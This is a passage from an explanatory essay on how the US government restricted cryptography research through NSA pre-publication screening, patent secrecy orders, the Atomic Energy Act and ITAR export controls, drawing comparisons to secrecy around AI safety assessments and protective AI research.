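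Inman suggested asking the intelligence committee for its conclusions about the danger. This was a fair way to let elected representatives check the evidence without publishing it. It did less for the researchers, who would still have to delay or change their papers for reasons they couldn't examine. Inman told the hearing that policing ideas would be extraordinarily difficult, and that he didn't think regulation could work unless the people it regulated had agreed to it.

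### The Public Cryptography Study Group

The American Council on Education, which represents colleges and universities, brought the two sides together in the Public Cryptography Study Group. It set up the group with NSF money after Inman called for talks and the secrecy order on George Davida's cipher device caused an outcry. The nine members included Davida, the NSA's general counsel, university administrators, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies. The group first met in March 1980.

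The group didn't seek security clearances, so the agency couldn't show its members why publication was dangerous. The NSA's general counsel suggested that they provisionally accept, on faith, that private cryptography might sometimes endanger national security. In May, the group voted 7–1 to consider a system for restraining publication, without yet deciding whether one was desirable.

Critics thought the group was badly equipped for this. Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who observed the May meeting, complained that few members knew any cryptology and that some had worked as consultants for the NSA. The House committee found that by mid-September the public members had still not received a 1978 Justice Department opinion that cast doubt on whether the arms regulations were constitutional.

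The group first considered a compulsory system, in which authors would have to submit every paper on cryptography to the NSA before publication, and the NSA would decide what counted as cryptography. Pierce describes two versions of the agency's proposal, one based on review before publication and the other on criminal penalties afterwards. Under both, publishing without the agency's licence would have been a crime. The group rejected compulsion, partly because its members felt unable to assess the need for secrecy and partly because they thought researchers would be more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system.

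A draft from the autumn of 1980 still contained an element of force. If an author and the NSA disagreed, a committee would advise the agency's director on whether the government should try to restrain publication. The final proposal was entirely voluntary:

1. The NSA would consult the relevant scientific societies, decide which areas of research to cover, and invite authors to submit their papers.
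2. Authors would send their papers to the agency at the same time as they sent them to a journal.
3. The agency would reply promptly, asking for any changes, deletions or delays and explaining them as far as it could.
4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
5. The author and the journal could ignore the result.

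Davida was the only member to dissent. In a minority report, he argued against any restraints and objected that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge that people could apply directly to real systems. He had told the House hearing that microprocessors allowed people to turn almost abstract ideas into machines overnight. He also feared that a voluntary system would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would use the group's report as evidence that controls were needed. These fears were reasonable, since the agency had just asked for compulsory controls. Pierce, citing the journalist James Bamford, says that the NSA later threatened to enforce restrictive laws when researchers didn't cooperate.

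By 1982, the voluntary screening scheme had handled about 46 papers. According to Wallerstein, the NSA thought that two of them had implications for national security, and it resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Pierce still considers the scheme a failure and quotes Bamford's judgement that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it.

Both accounts may be partly right. Forty-six papers is a substantial number for a field that published fewer than a hundred a year, but many may have come from a few cooperative institutions such as MIT, while other researchers sent nothing. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that the scheme ran for about a decade before it "fell apart", as Inman put it, because the uses of cryptography had multiplied.

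Authors chose whether to submit their papers, and anyone who expected the NSA to object had a reason not to, so the low number of objections doesn't show that dangerous papers were rare. The agency worried most about a "blockbuster" paper that reported a radical breakthrough and slipped through the system. It also disliked reviewing papers at the same time as the journals, since the journals' referees might already have read a paper by the time the agency objected. Hellman thought researchers could spread their results even earlier, by giving a hundred talks before submitting a paper. The scheme could work when an author was willing to change a few paragraphs, but it was much less useful for a paper like *New Directions in Cryptography*, whose central idea was what the agency wanted to keep secret.

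Earlier attempts at voluntary censorship had also had mixed results. Pierce writes that the press rules of the First World War largely failed because the information appeared in publications that hadn't joined the scheme. The Office of Censorship did better in the Second World War with a short code that identified specific types of military information, and compliance was generally good. The NSA would have found this hard to copy, because a precise list of forbidden topics in cryptography would have shown foreign governments where to look.

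### Unpublished AI assessments in 2026

In 2026, the United States government told its AI testing centre to stop publishing assessments of AI models, and the White House did not publish its framework for reviewing them. According to a column in Semafor, the White House had discussed with the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic how to evaluate the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models, but it didn't plan to release the details.

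Both decisions concern the government's own work. A government can withhold its own test results without private researchers' cooperation, whereas the study group's scheme depended on researchers agreeing to show their papers to the NSA. Neither decision stops an independent researcher who finds the same weakness in a model from publishing it.

However, the secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the government's tests are any good. Users of DES faced a similar problem, having to rely on the NSA's assurance that the cipher was sound. AI safety advocates have criticised the secrecy, and the Semafor columnist agrees that it does little to inspire confidence. But he thinks there isn't much to hide yet, because few people expect anyone to be able to truly certify a model as safe. He also argues that the government would want to keep some of what it learns about cyberattacks and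 defences private anyway.

One part of the White House framework is closer to the study group's scheme. The government asked developers to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release, which gives officials an early look at private work. But the request covers only finished models from a few companies, so a developer could still publish a paper on a better misuse filter without submitting it first. Screening AI papers would affect many more people, including university researchers. Officials would also have no working system to test and would have to predict what readers might do with an idea.

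## Secrecy orders and the classification of privately made ideas

The NSA's screening scheme was voluntary for authors, but a secrecy order requires no consent. In April 1978, at the NSA's request, the Patent Office sent one order to a professor in Milwaukee and another to three engineers in Seattle. It withdrew both within six months.

The power behind these orders dates from 1917, when Congress let the Patent Office withhold a patent while the country was at war. Congress dropped the wartime condition in 1940 and made the power permanent in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. In 1980, the House Committee on Government Operations complained that Congress had never set down a rationale for keeping inventions secret in peacetime.

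### How a secrecy order works

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited period in exchange for telling the public how the invention works. The inventor first files an application with the Patent Office, whose staff check every application against lists of sensitive technologies that the defence agencies supply. In the 1979 financial year, according to the House Committee on Government Operations, the office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 of them to defence agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of those 243 applications, 200 arrived with security markings, usually because a government body or contractor had filed them, and 43 arrived without. Officials call private inventors who receive orders "John Does".

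The rules for requesting a secrecy order depend on who owns the invention. If a government agency has a property interest in it, that agency alone may request an order, and it need only believe that disclosure might do harm. Otherwise, the test is stricter, and the head of a defence agency must believe that disclosure would do harm. The committee found that the Defense Department had delegated this judgement far down its ranks.

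The Commissioner of Patents must then issue the order. The Patent Office can try to dissuade the agency by pointing out that the invention has already been published, but it can do little else. The order covers the subject matter of the application, so an inventor can't avoid it by abandoning the application.

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) issues three types of secrecy order. According to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), the mildest lets the applicant file in certain foreign countries and forbids only disclosures that would be unlawful exports. Another requires the applicant to handle classified technical data like any other classified material. A general order covers the remaining cases.

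A secrecy order lasts for a year, and the agency can renew it without limit. The Act suspends the yearly review during a national emergency, so the emergency that President Truman declared in 1950 kept old orders in force without renewal until March 1979. In 1980, three applications from the 1930s were still secret at the NSA's request.

Anyone who wilfully discloses the invention faces a fine of up to $10,000, two years in prison, or both. The Commissioner can also treat the application as abandoned. This forfeits any claim to compensation, according to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*. As of 1980, the government had never prosecuted anyone for breaking an order.

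An inventor who objects must first petition the Patent Office, which passes the petition to the agency that wanted the order. The inventor can then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Only three appeals reached the Secretary between 1958 and 1980, and each time the order ended before the Secretary ruled. The Patent Office now expects about five petitions a year to lift an order. That is very few for more than 6,000 orders, but most of them cover inventions by the government or its contractors, who have little reason to object.

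### George Davida's cipher device

Davida's device produced a stream of random-looking bits to mix with a message. A reader commenting on Schneier's blog (2021) identified the patent and described the design. The device used a shift register, a row of bits that moves along one place at a time while a circuit computes a new bit from some of the old ones. When that computation is simple enough, an eavesdropper can work out the whole register from a short stretch of its output. Davida added a more complicated, non-linear circuit.

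The Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, which held the patent rights, applied for a patent in October 1977. The secrecy order of 21 April 1978 went to the foundation, Davida and one of his graduate students. Frank Cassell, an administrator at the university, told Congress that the order gave no reason, no end date and no method of appeal.

The secrecy order was hard to enforce at a university. Davida told the House Committee on Government Operations that he first heard of the order by telephone, while several waiting students listened. His department's secretary might have sent his technical report to anyone who asked, and he had put some of the material in a grant proposal. He still had to give the government the names of people he had sent the report to. He disliked involving colleagues and worried he might have to prove he hadn't leaked the report.

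The university's chancellor wrote to the director of the National Science Foundation for help. Before the director could reply, the *Milwaukee Sentinel* printed the story and *The New York Times* picked it up. On 15 June, Davida received a one-paragraph document lifting the order.

Inman blamed a procedure under which "a middle level employee could say no", and he accepted that the agency had tried to enforce a limit that others had already passed. He also said that Davida would have had no trouble if he had published in academic journals. He described the law fairly, but this made the order hard to defend, because a foreign government would learn as much from a journal as from a patent.

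The law also arguably barred the Patent Office from showing Davida's application to the NSA. The patent records that the government had rights in the invention because the National Science Foundation had paid for some of the work. The committee thought the Act plainly prohibited showing such applications to other agencies, since only the agency with the property interest could ask for a secrecy order. But it was unclear whether a right to use an invention without owning it counted as a property interest. An Atomic Energy Commission lawyer had asked Congress that question in 1951, and 29 years later neither Congress nor the courts had answered it.

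### The Seattle voice scrambler

Carl Nicolai, William Raike and David Miller applied for their patent on 20 October 1977. They had designed a cheap scrambler for telephones and radios and planned to sell it. It used spread-spectrum techniques, which spread a signal across a wide range of frequencies in a pattern that the sender and receiver share. Without the pattern, an eavesdropper has trouble separating the signal from noise.

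This time Inman himself made the decision. The comment on Schneier's blog quotes a declassified NSA history, *NSA Comes Out of the Closet*, whose author's name is still secret. LWN's *Security quote of the week* (2021) dates the history to spring 1996. Neither the agency's research directorate nor its communications security directorate thought the scrambler needed classifying. Howard Rosenblum, who ran communications security, said it used well-known techniques in a sophisticated way. He thought it was "too late to try to close the door" because so many unclassified spread-spectrum systems already existed. The operations directorate considered the device potentially dangerous and wanted a secrecy order, and Inman decided to "err on the side of national security".

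Inman later told Congress that he had faced a "split decision" and that the Act forced him to decide quickly. The split followed the agency's two missions, protecting communications and intercepting them. The staff responsible for protection saw no point in the order, but Inman overruled them because the device might make interception harder.

Nicolai publicly accused the NSA of a plan "to limit the privacy of the American people". The Patent Office lifted the order on 11 October 1978, nine days before the inventors' deadline for claiming their American filing date in most other countries. A slightly longer order could have damaged their foreign rights as well. They received their patent in February 1980. Inman complained, probably correctly, that the inventors' publicity had made the order an advertisement for the device, because people would assume that anything the NSA wanted to restrict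 was worth buying.

He told Congress that the two cases showed "not a faulty law but inadequate Government attention to its application", and the agency set up an internal board to review such requests. A board could have caught the Davida order, which came from a middle-level employee. It's less clear that it would have helped Nicolai, since senior staff had already reviewed his scrambler and the director had disregarded most of them.

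### Shamir's identification scheme

Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, ran into the same law in January 1987. He and two colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, Uriel Feige and Amos Fiat, had applied for an American patent on a way to prove one's identity using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that you know a secret without revealing it.

Here is how the scheme works with small numbers. Alice's secret is 10. She publishes 23, the remainder when 10² is divided by 77. To identify herself to Bob, she picks a random number, such as 5, and sends him its square, 25. Bob then tosses a coin. On heads, he asks for the random number and checks that its square is 25. On tails, he asks for the random number times her secret, which is 50, and checks that 50² and 25 × 23 leave the same remainder when divided by 77, which is 36. An impostor can prepare for either request but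 not both, so Bob catches her half the time. After twenty rounds with fresh random numbers, her chance of getting through is about one in a million. A real system replaces 77 with the product of two enormous primes, so nobody can work back from the published number to the secret.

The Army requested the order, which required the inventors to warn Americans who already knew of the work. But the inventors were Israelis working in Israel, and they had already presented their results to other researchers. The government soon withdrew the order, with the NSA's help, according to contemporary accounts, and the inventors received their patent in 1988. Like the order on Davida's device, this one covered a technique that protects its users and that other people already knew about.

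### Compensation for a secret invention

The Act entitles inventors to "just compensation" for harm caused by an order and for any government use of the invention. The House Committee on Government Operations called this right "more illusory than real". Inventors had filed 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders. The department had denied ten and settled eight, five of them only after the inventor sued. One ended in a special act of Congress, and the other ten were still pending, half of them in court.

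Large companies had the most success in getting compensation. International Telephone and Telegraph received $1 million in 1961, plus future licence fees, for a radar invention that had been under a secrecy order from 1941 to 1945. General Electric waited until 1977 for $400,000 in a similar case. Both payments covered the government's use of the inventions as well as the secrecy, and the Army's lawyers said that secrecy was often a small part of such settlements.

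Losses caused by secrecy alone are much harder to show. David Pelton Moore, who was 102 at the time of the committee's report, had invented an explosive with a rubber binder and interested the United Mine Workers in paying for its production. He filed for a patent in 1955, and a secrecy order the next year ended the deal. Moore never learned which agency had asked for it. An inventor in his position has to estimate the value of sales that never happened, for a product that customers weren't allowed to hear about. The defence agencies also held that an inventor had lost nothing if the government was the only possible buyer and chose not to use the invention.

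The courts haven't made compensation much easier to get. In *Constant v. United States* (1980), according to Sierra IP Law, the Court of Claims accepted that lost financing and lost licensing deals could support a claim, but the inventor got nothing after the trial because his evidence of damage was speculative. In *Hornback v. United States* (1994), an appeals court held that inventors must use the Act's procedure and can't sue separately under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. If an agency and an inventor disagree about the amount, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair and leave the inventor to sue for the rest.

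### How many orders are in force

The number of orders fell after annual reviews resumed in 1979 and has since climbed above its 1958 level.

| Date | Orders in force | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1951 | 3,435 | House Committee on Government Operations |
| End of 1958 | 6,149 | House Committee on Government Operations |
| 1980 | about 3,500 | House Committee on Government Operations |
| September 2018 | 5,792 | Federation of American Scientists |
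| September 2020 | 5,915 | Aftergood |
| September 2024 | 6,471 | Aftergood |

The 2024 total is the latest official one and comes from Patent Office figures that Aftergood collected in *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The video *Your patent sucks*, an unofficial source, gives 6,543 for 2025.

In the 2024 financial year, the Patent Office imposed 356 new secrecy orders, almost three times as many as the year before, and lifted 40. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) reports about 50 a year out of 600,000 applications, which is close to the official counts for 2020 and 2021 but far too low for 2024. Even 356 orders would affect only about one in 1,700 applications.

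None of the 356 orders was imposed on a private inventor. The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of them. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) counted 43 "John Doe" orders, the kind imposed on private inventors, in 2018. There was one in 2022 and there were 25 in 2023. The federation regards these orders as constitutionally suspect because they restrict a private citizen's speech before a court has considered the matter. It also points out that the government hasn't released its current criteria for choosing inventions, so outsiders don't know which technologies it is watching.

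The NSA started the fight over public cryptography, but it rarely uses this power today. According to Aftergood's figures, it asked for only two of the 674 new secrecy orders between 2020 and 2024. The figures don't show whether this is because the agency became more cautious after 1978 or because fewer people now try to patent ciphers that concern it.

### Why classification stops at most private research

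Without a patent application to act on, officials could try to classify the research itself, but President Carter's 1978 order generally required the government to have a "proprietary interest" in it first. The order's current successor, President Obama's Executive Order 13526 of 2009, applies only to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. It also forbids classifying basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security.

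The House Committee on Government Operations worried that agencies might too easily acquire a "proprietary interest" in private ideas and so bring them into the secrecy system. It recommended the stricter phrase "property interest", as in the Invention Secrecy Act.

Miles Foy of the Justice Department advised the committee to think less about ownership and more about when the government could stop or punish disclosure. A well-drafted criminal statute could forbid disclosure if the danger were serious enough. Without a statute, the government might persuade a court to block a disclosure that gravely endangered national defence, but only in rare cases. It could sometimes enforce a secrecy agreement against someone who had signed one. Against a stranger who had signed nothing, without a statute or an extraordinary danger, it "may have no remedy at all". Diffie and Hellman were strangers in this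 sense, as is a researcher who studies AI models at home without government money or a security clearance.

### Born secret and the hydrogen bomb article

Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes information about them "born secret". The Act's category of "Restricted Data" covers the design, manufacture and use of the weapons, the production of nuclear material, and the use of that material to generate energy, except for information the government has released. The government can ask a court to stop publication, and it can prosecute.

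In May 1978, a Justice Department memo reprinted in the committee's hearings called these controls perhaps the closest analogy to controls on public cryptography. Nobody seemed to have challenged them under the First Amendment, the memo noted, but a challenge came within a year.

The activist Howard Morland wrote an article for the political magazine *The Progressive* that claimed to explain the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. Although he had pieced it together from public sources, the Department of Energy argued in *United States v. Progressive* (1979) that the article was Restricted Data. In March, Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publication. He relied on a specific statute, and he thought that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, a greater harm than wrongly restricting the press for a time.

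The injunction lasted about six months. In September, while the case was on appeal, a newspaper printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article. No higher court decided whether "born secret" is constitutional when applied to a private person who works from public material.

The case is therefore a weak precedent for either side. It supports the government in that a judge did stop a magazine from printing technical information that its author had worked out for himself. But the order was only temporary, and it concerned the most destructive weapon in existence, under a law written for that weapon. Officials who wanted to stop a paper on ciphers had no such law. The injunction also failed in practice because other people could reconstruct the idea from public sources, as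 Morland had, and the court had no power over those it didn't know about.

### Which AI research a secrecy order could reach

A secrecy order can cover an AI technique as easily as a cipher if someone applies for a patent on it. No published figures show how much protective AI research people patent, but researchers' motives give some idea.

Researchers in safety training and interpretability usually want others to read and build on their work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the ratings guide further training, became standard largely through published papers. A company that develops a misuse filter would often do better to keep the details as a trade secret. Companies run these filters on their own computers, so it would struggle to tell whether a rival was infringing its patent, and a published description might help people evade the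 filter. Patents make most sense for tools that find and repair software flaws, because security firms sell these to customers and competitors can copy them.

Many companies both patent and publish. Because an applicant is free to disclose an invention until a secrecy order arrives, they can publish early enough to leave the government little to suppress. In January 1980, the Patent Office had a backlog of 64 working days before security screening. Even if screening is much faster today, a laboratory that files an application and posts the paper the next day will have readers around the world before anyone in the Navy has seen the application.

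Secrecy orders therefore miss both the researchers who publish everything and the companies that publish nothing. They are most likely to catch a small firm that applies for a patent because it hopes to make a deal with investors, as Moore did with his explosive. Sierra IP Law warns that start-ups are especially exposed because they often depend on patents to raise money. Secrecy orders would be a poor way to choose which AI research to keep from an adversary.

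An order might still allow some use of a protective technique. During the Second World War, the Navy had a paint that kept ships' hulls clean for 18 months. A Navy lawyer told Congress in 1950 that he could hand anyone a barrel of it and defy them to copy it in a reasonable time, but that the patent application "tells the complete story". Similarly, a company could perhaps run a misuse filter on its own servers while keeping the design secret. The comparison is imperfect, since users can learn how a filter behaves by sending it thousands of requests, and it does not hold for a tool that customers must install and inspect on their own machines.

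### What would let the government classify the rest

The easiest way for the government to gain control over research is to pay for it. A grant can require the researcher to submit results for review, as the National Science Foundation's 1980 award to Adleman did. A contract gives the government more control, because the 2009 order directly covers work that a company produces for the government. If a defence agency hired an AI company to build a flaw-finding tool, it could classify the results from the start. The company could still refuse the contract and do the research with its own money.

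Officials can also limit what a company publishes when they share secrets with it. An AI developer whose staff hold clearances and study classified reports of cyberattacks may be unable to publish a defence based on them. IBM accepted a similar limit when it worked with the NSA on DES. The restriction affects only work that uses or reveals the classified information, but that work may be hard to separate from the rest once the same people do both.

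The government could also acquire the technique by buying the rights to it or the company that owns it. Something less, such as a non-exclusive licence, might be enough, but Congress left a very similar question open in 1951. A broad answer would matter a great deal in AI, since the government could then gain some claim over a technique just by becoming a customer. But buying an ordinary commercial product doesn't normally give the buyer control of the research behind it, and a company could contest the claim.

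Congress would have to pass a statute like the Atomic Energy Act to control researchers who take no government funding, see no classified information and sell nothing to the government. Inman failed to get such a statute for cryptography. One for protective AI research would be harder to draft than the nuclear law, which can define its subject by reference to weapons and a few rare materials. AI researchers use ordinary computers and mathematics, and a method for understanding a model may appear in a safety paper and soon afterwards in a commercial product. Under Foy's test, the government would also have to show that the danger from disclosure justifies the ban. It might manage this for a tool that reliably breaks into power stations' computers, but it would have a much weaker argument for most work on interpretability.

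Even a lawful ban could defeat the purpose of a defensive technique. In 1963, the Patent Office put a secrecy order on radar-absorbing tiles that Conductron, a Michigan company, made for the F-111 aircraft. The company told the Air Force in 1970 that the material had civilian uses, but that it couldn't tell most engineers in government and industry that the tiles existed. The Air Force declassified the tiles that September, but the secrecy order on the patent application stayed in force until February 1975. Tiles for one aircraft can still work under such secrecy, but a repair for widely used software protects only the people who hear about it and install it.

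## How the munitions list controlled encryption

Export control applied to the item itself, so anyone with a program that could keep messages secret needed permission to send it abroad. This was true even if no one had applied for a patent and the government had no stake in the work.

The munitions list barely restricted encryption inside the United States. Americans could buy, sell and use encryption of any strength and import foreign products without a licence. The main domestic burden was that companies that made cryptographic software had to register with the State Department, even if they never meant to export it.

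The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of its report on cryptography policy, gives two reasons for controlling exports. Officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption, although senior intelligence staff accepted that they would lose access to foreign messages in the long run. They also wanted to see what the industry was building. A company that applied for a licence had to explain its product to the government, and sometimes had to change it to get approval.

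### What the list covered

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 allows the president to name items as "defense articles", which generally need a licence for export. Under an executive order, the State Department exercised this power through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Encryption came under Category XIII, "Auxiliary Military Equipment". The entry covered cryptographic systems, components and software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information or information systems", as the federal judge Patel (1996) quotes it in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*.

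The munitions list controlled encryption products based on what they could do, regardless of who would use them. A program for encrypting medical records was covered, just as an army radio was. The entry left out some commercial uses, such as cash machines, and by 1990 the State Department had given up control of products that only checked a user's identity or detected changes to data. But officials sometimes went beyond the text and claimed control over programs that had no encryption if they had a "socket" where customers could plug in their own.

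The ITAR also covered technical data, meaning information needed to design, make or operate a listed item. The definition excluded general principles commonly taught in schools and universities, and information in the public domain. The public domain included anything "published and generally accessible" through bookshops, libraries or open conferences, as well as the results of university research that scientists ordinarily publish.

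Exporting a defence article meant sending or taking it out of the country in any manner, but disclosing technical data to a foreigner was enough to count as exporting it.

As a result, the same cipher could fall under different rules depending on how its author wrote it down. A description in English was technical data at most, and publishing it took it outside the ITAR. Source code, the form of a program that people write and read, counted as a defence article. The public-domain exemption applied only to technical data, so source code remained controlled even after its author published it. Daniel Bernstein encountered this distinction when he asked about a cipher he had written.

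The rules on sharing cryptographic information were also confusing. In a February 1980 newsletter, the State Department explained that researchers could publish cryptographic data in the United States without approval, but needed approval to disclose it to foreigners in a talk, even though foreigners could read the published version. Later wording of the ITAR partly resolved this inconsistency by treating open conferences as a form of publication. According to the National Research Council, the government generally didn't enforce the technical data rules, but academics were still unsure whether they could teach cryptography to foreign graduate students.

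### Getting a licence

A company that wanted to sell encryption abroad first had to know which department controlled its product, because cryptography appeared on both the State Department's munitions list and the Commerce Department's list. If this was unclear, the company could file a commodity jurisdiction request with the State Department's Office of Defense Trade Controls, which consulted the Defense and Commerce Departments before deciding.

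This decision often mattered more than the licence itself, because the two lists worked so differently.

| | Munitions list (State) | Commerce list |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Broad categories of "inherently military" items | Items defined by technical performance |
| Time limit for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusal | General, such as the national interest | Specific, such as a high risk of diversion to a banned country |
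| Similar products sold abroad | State may ignore them | Commerce must consider them |
| Review by a judge | No | Yes |

A product that moved to the Commerce list usually needed only one government review before the company could sell it to customers in most countries. But the State Department usually moved only the object code, the version that a computer runs, and kept the source code on the munitions list because a buyer could modify it more easily.

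A company whose product stayed on the munitions list applied for a licence to send it to a particular foreign customer for stated uses. The company had to write those limits into the sales contract and take reasonable steps to enforce them. Until 1983, every export of cryptography needed its own licence. After that, the department also approved distribution arrangements, which let a foreign distributor resell a product to many customers under one licence. From September 1994, an American company could act as its own distributor.

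The NSA judged how each export would affect national security, and it did much of this work before the company applied. Companies discussed their designs with the agency, which might ask for changes. When the application arrived, officials often already knew the product and could decide within a few weeks. National security officials told the National Research Council that they approved nearly all applications. Companies replied that they didn't apply when the early discussions went badly. The high approval rate is therefore a poor measure of how much the agency blocked.

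The NSA usually wouldn't promise to approve a product that didn't exist yet. This was reasonable, since a cipher can turn out weaker or stronger in a finished program than it looks on paper. But a company had to pay for development before it could find out whether it could export the product. If the State Department then refused, it might not give a reason, because the reason might be classified, and the company had no independent body to appeal to.

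The State Department could also hold up an export when the NSA had no objection. It delayed an American bank's request to send encryption equipment to its branch in China because of China's record on human rights, and the contract went to a Swiss firm. The law classed the equipment as munitions bound for a country under sanctions, even though it would have protected an American company from eavesdroppers.

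### Who could have strong encryption

Many foreign users could get strong American encryption legally. Products made only for banking or money transactions were exempt from the munitions list and could have keys of any length. The government created this exemption when banks were the main customers for encryption, and it recognised that the world's financial system needed good protection.

The State Department also had an unwritten practice of generally licensing strong encryption for internal use by American companies' foreign offices and subsidiaries. Banks, insurers and stockbrokers, even foreign-owned ones, could get it for their wider communications. These licences often covered products using 56-bit DES, and sometimes products with longer keys.

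The regulations didn't include this practice, so companies couldn't count on it. Officials told one American firm that its request to use its own encryption with its foreign offices would be "no problem", but more than a year later it was still waiting for the licence. Companies also struggled to tell whether a foreign customer was under enough American control to qualify.

For years, an American who took an encrypted laptop abroad on business needed a temporary export licence or risked criminal penalties. In February 1994 the government promised to exempt personal use, but it took two years to do so. The new rule required travellers to keep the encryption product with them or locked up, for example in a hotel safe, and to keep a record of each trip for five years.

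### The 40-bit arrangement

Case-by-case negotiation did not suit software that companies wanted to sell to millions of people. From 1990, the State Department could move mass-market programs to the Commerce list one at a time. In 1992, an agreement between the government and the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, gave companies a much more predictable way to get their programs moved.

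A program qualified if it used RC2 or RC4, two ciphers owned by RSA Data Security, with a 40-bit key. To prevent evasion of the limit, the program couldn't encrypt the same data with both ciphers, and it had to stop customers and other programs from altering its encryption. If it used public-key cryptography to exchange its 40-bit keys, the number that secured the exchange could be at most 512 bits long.

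The State Department then checked the program with a "vector test":

1. It sent the company some test data and a random key.
2. The company encrypted the data with its program, using that key.
3. The company returned the result, and the department compared it with the correct answer.

If the two results matched, the program automatically moved to the Commerce list. A match showed that the company had used the approved cipher, because a different cipher would almost certainly have produced a different result. The department published these technical conditions in its newsletter rather than in formal regulations, so it could change them without asking for public comment.

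A 40-bit key is weak because it has only 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tries a million keys a second can try them all in about 13 days. A DES key has 56 bits, and the 16 extra bits multiply the work by 65,536, so the same computer would need about 2,300 years. On average, an attacker finds the key after trying half the possible keys. The table also shows the time for a thousand such computers working together.

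| Key length | Possible keys | One computer | A thousand computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 13 days | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,300 years | 2.3 years |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 585,000 years | 585 years |

A million keys a second was a realistic speed, since a student's single graphics computer managed about 830,000 in January 1996. An intelligence agency with a thousand such machines could have read any one message encrypted with a 40-bit key within minutes. But it could have broken only about 160 keys a day, so even weak encryption would have hindered an agency that wanted to search traffic in bulk.

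The National Research Council looked for an analysis explaining why the limit was 40 bits and found none. It thought the number was probably a political compromise. Many outsiders assumed that the NSA allowed only exports it could easily break. The council pointed out that anyone who reasons this way will distrust any limit the NSA accepts. That is a good answer in general, but critics of the 40-bit limit didn't need to infer weakness from the NSA's approval, because 40-bit keys were short enough to break by trying every possible key.

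### Posting a program on the internet

An American who mailed a disk of encryption software to France had plainly exported it. But it was unclear whether the upload or the download was the export when an American put the same program on a computer in Ohio and someone in Paris downloaded it. If it was the download, it was also unclear how the American could have prevented it. The National Research Council found no formal document that answered these questions.

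A State Department letter of March 1994 to a lawyer in private practice appeared to allow posting encryption software online if the host computer accepted only users connecting from the United States and Canada. It also seemed to allow keeping the software in a directory whose name changed every few minutes, with a public file giving the current name and a notice that the program was for American and Canadian use only. Foreign users could still get the program, but they would have to knowingly ignore the notice. The letter gave no formal protection to anyone else, and such opinions didn't bind the department even towards the people who had asked for them.

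Phil Zimmermann's Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypts email with public-key cryptography, came out before this letter existed. Users of such a system need to know that a published key belongs to the person named on it, or an impostor could substitute his own. PGP let users vouch for each other's keys, so two people who had never met could rely on intermediaries they both trusted, and no government or company had to run the system.

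In June 1991, somebody posted PGP to Usenet, a network of discussion groups with readers around the world. According to the IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996), Zimmermann always maintained that he had not put it on the internet. His lawyer, Philip Dubois, said in The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* that he had given it to friends as a political statement. Zimmermann had also warned people not to use or download it outside the United States.

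In 1993, Philip Zimmermann became the target of a criminal investigation into possible violations of export law. Arthur, in *The Independent*, gave the maximum jail term as 51 months. The investigation lasted until 11 January 1996, when William Keane, a federal prosecutor in San Jose, told Zimmermann's lawyer, Philip Dubois, by letter that the government wouldn't prosecute. Dubois reproduced the letter in *News Release* (1996), a message to a cryptography mailing list, and thanked the lawyers who had worked on the case, mostly for free. One of them had represented a second person under investigation, whom the defence never named.

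The government gave no reason. Dubois suggested that Zimmermann might not have broken the law. He also suggested that prosecutors might have feared a ruling that posting a program on an American computer wasn't an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. Dubois was not neutral, but his guesses fit the uncertainty in the rules. Keane insisted that nothing had changed. In a message to the same list, McCullagh (1996) quoted Keane's warning to the *Wall Street Journal*: "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export." Dubois agreed and told readers that exporting cryptographic software was still illegal.

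The National Research Council thought the real concern was PGP's popularity, because two copies of a good encryption program abroad posed no plausible threat to national security, but 20 million might. The regulations didn't mention the number of users, so the government had to treat the release of one copy as the offence. By the time it opened the investigation, it couldn't get the program back, though it could punish the people who had released it.

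### Export relief in exchange for keys

The government also worried that encryption would defeat wiretaps at home, where export law didn't apply. In 1992, AT&T announced a telephone security device that used DES. Police with a court order could still record a call made with such a device, but they would hear only noise.

On 16 April 1993, the White House proposed key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the key that unlocks a conversation. Callers would be safe from ordinary eavesdroppers, but investigators with legal authority could obtain the key. The encryption ran on a microchip called Clipper, which used Skipjack, a classified cipher designed by the NSA.

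The government adopted the Clipper scheme as a federal standard in February 1994, although almost everyone who sent written comments had opposed it. The standard was voluntary for both federal agencies and private companies. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), AT&T put Clipper into its telephone device. But no law required other companies to do the same, so the government needed to offer them an incentive.

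The export rules gave the Clinton administration something to bargain with. In August 1995, it proposed moving software with keys of up to 64 bits to the Commerce list, provided that the keys were "properly escrowed". A 64-bit key has about 16.8 million times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, so criminals would have found it much harder to break by brute force. American investigators could still have obtained the key from whoever held it in escrow.

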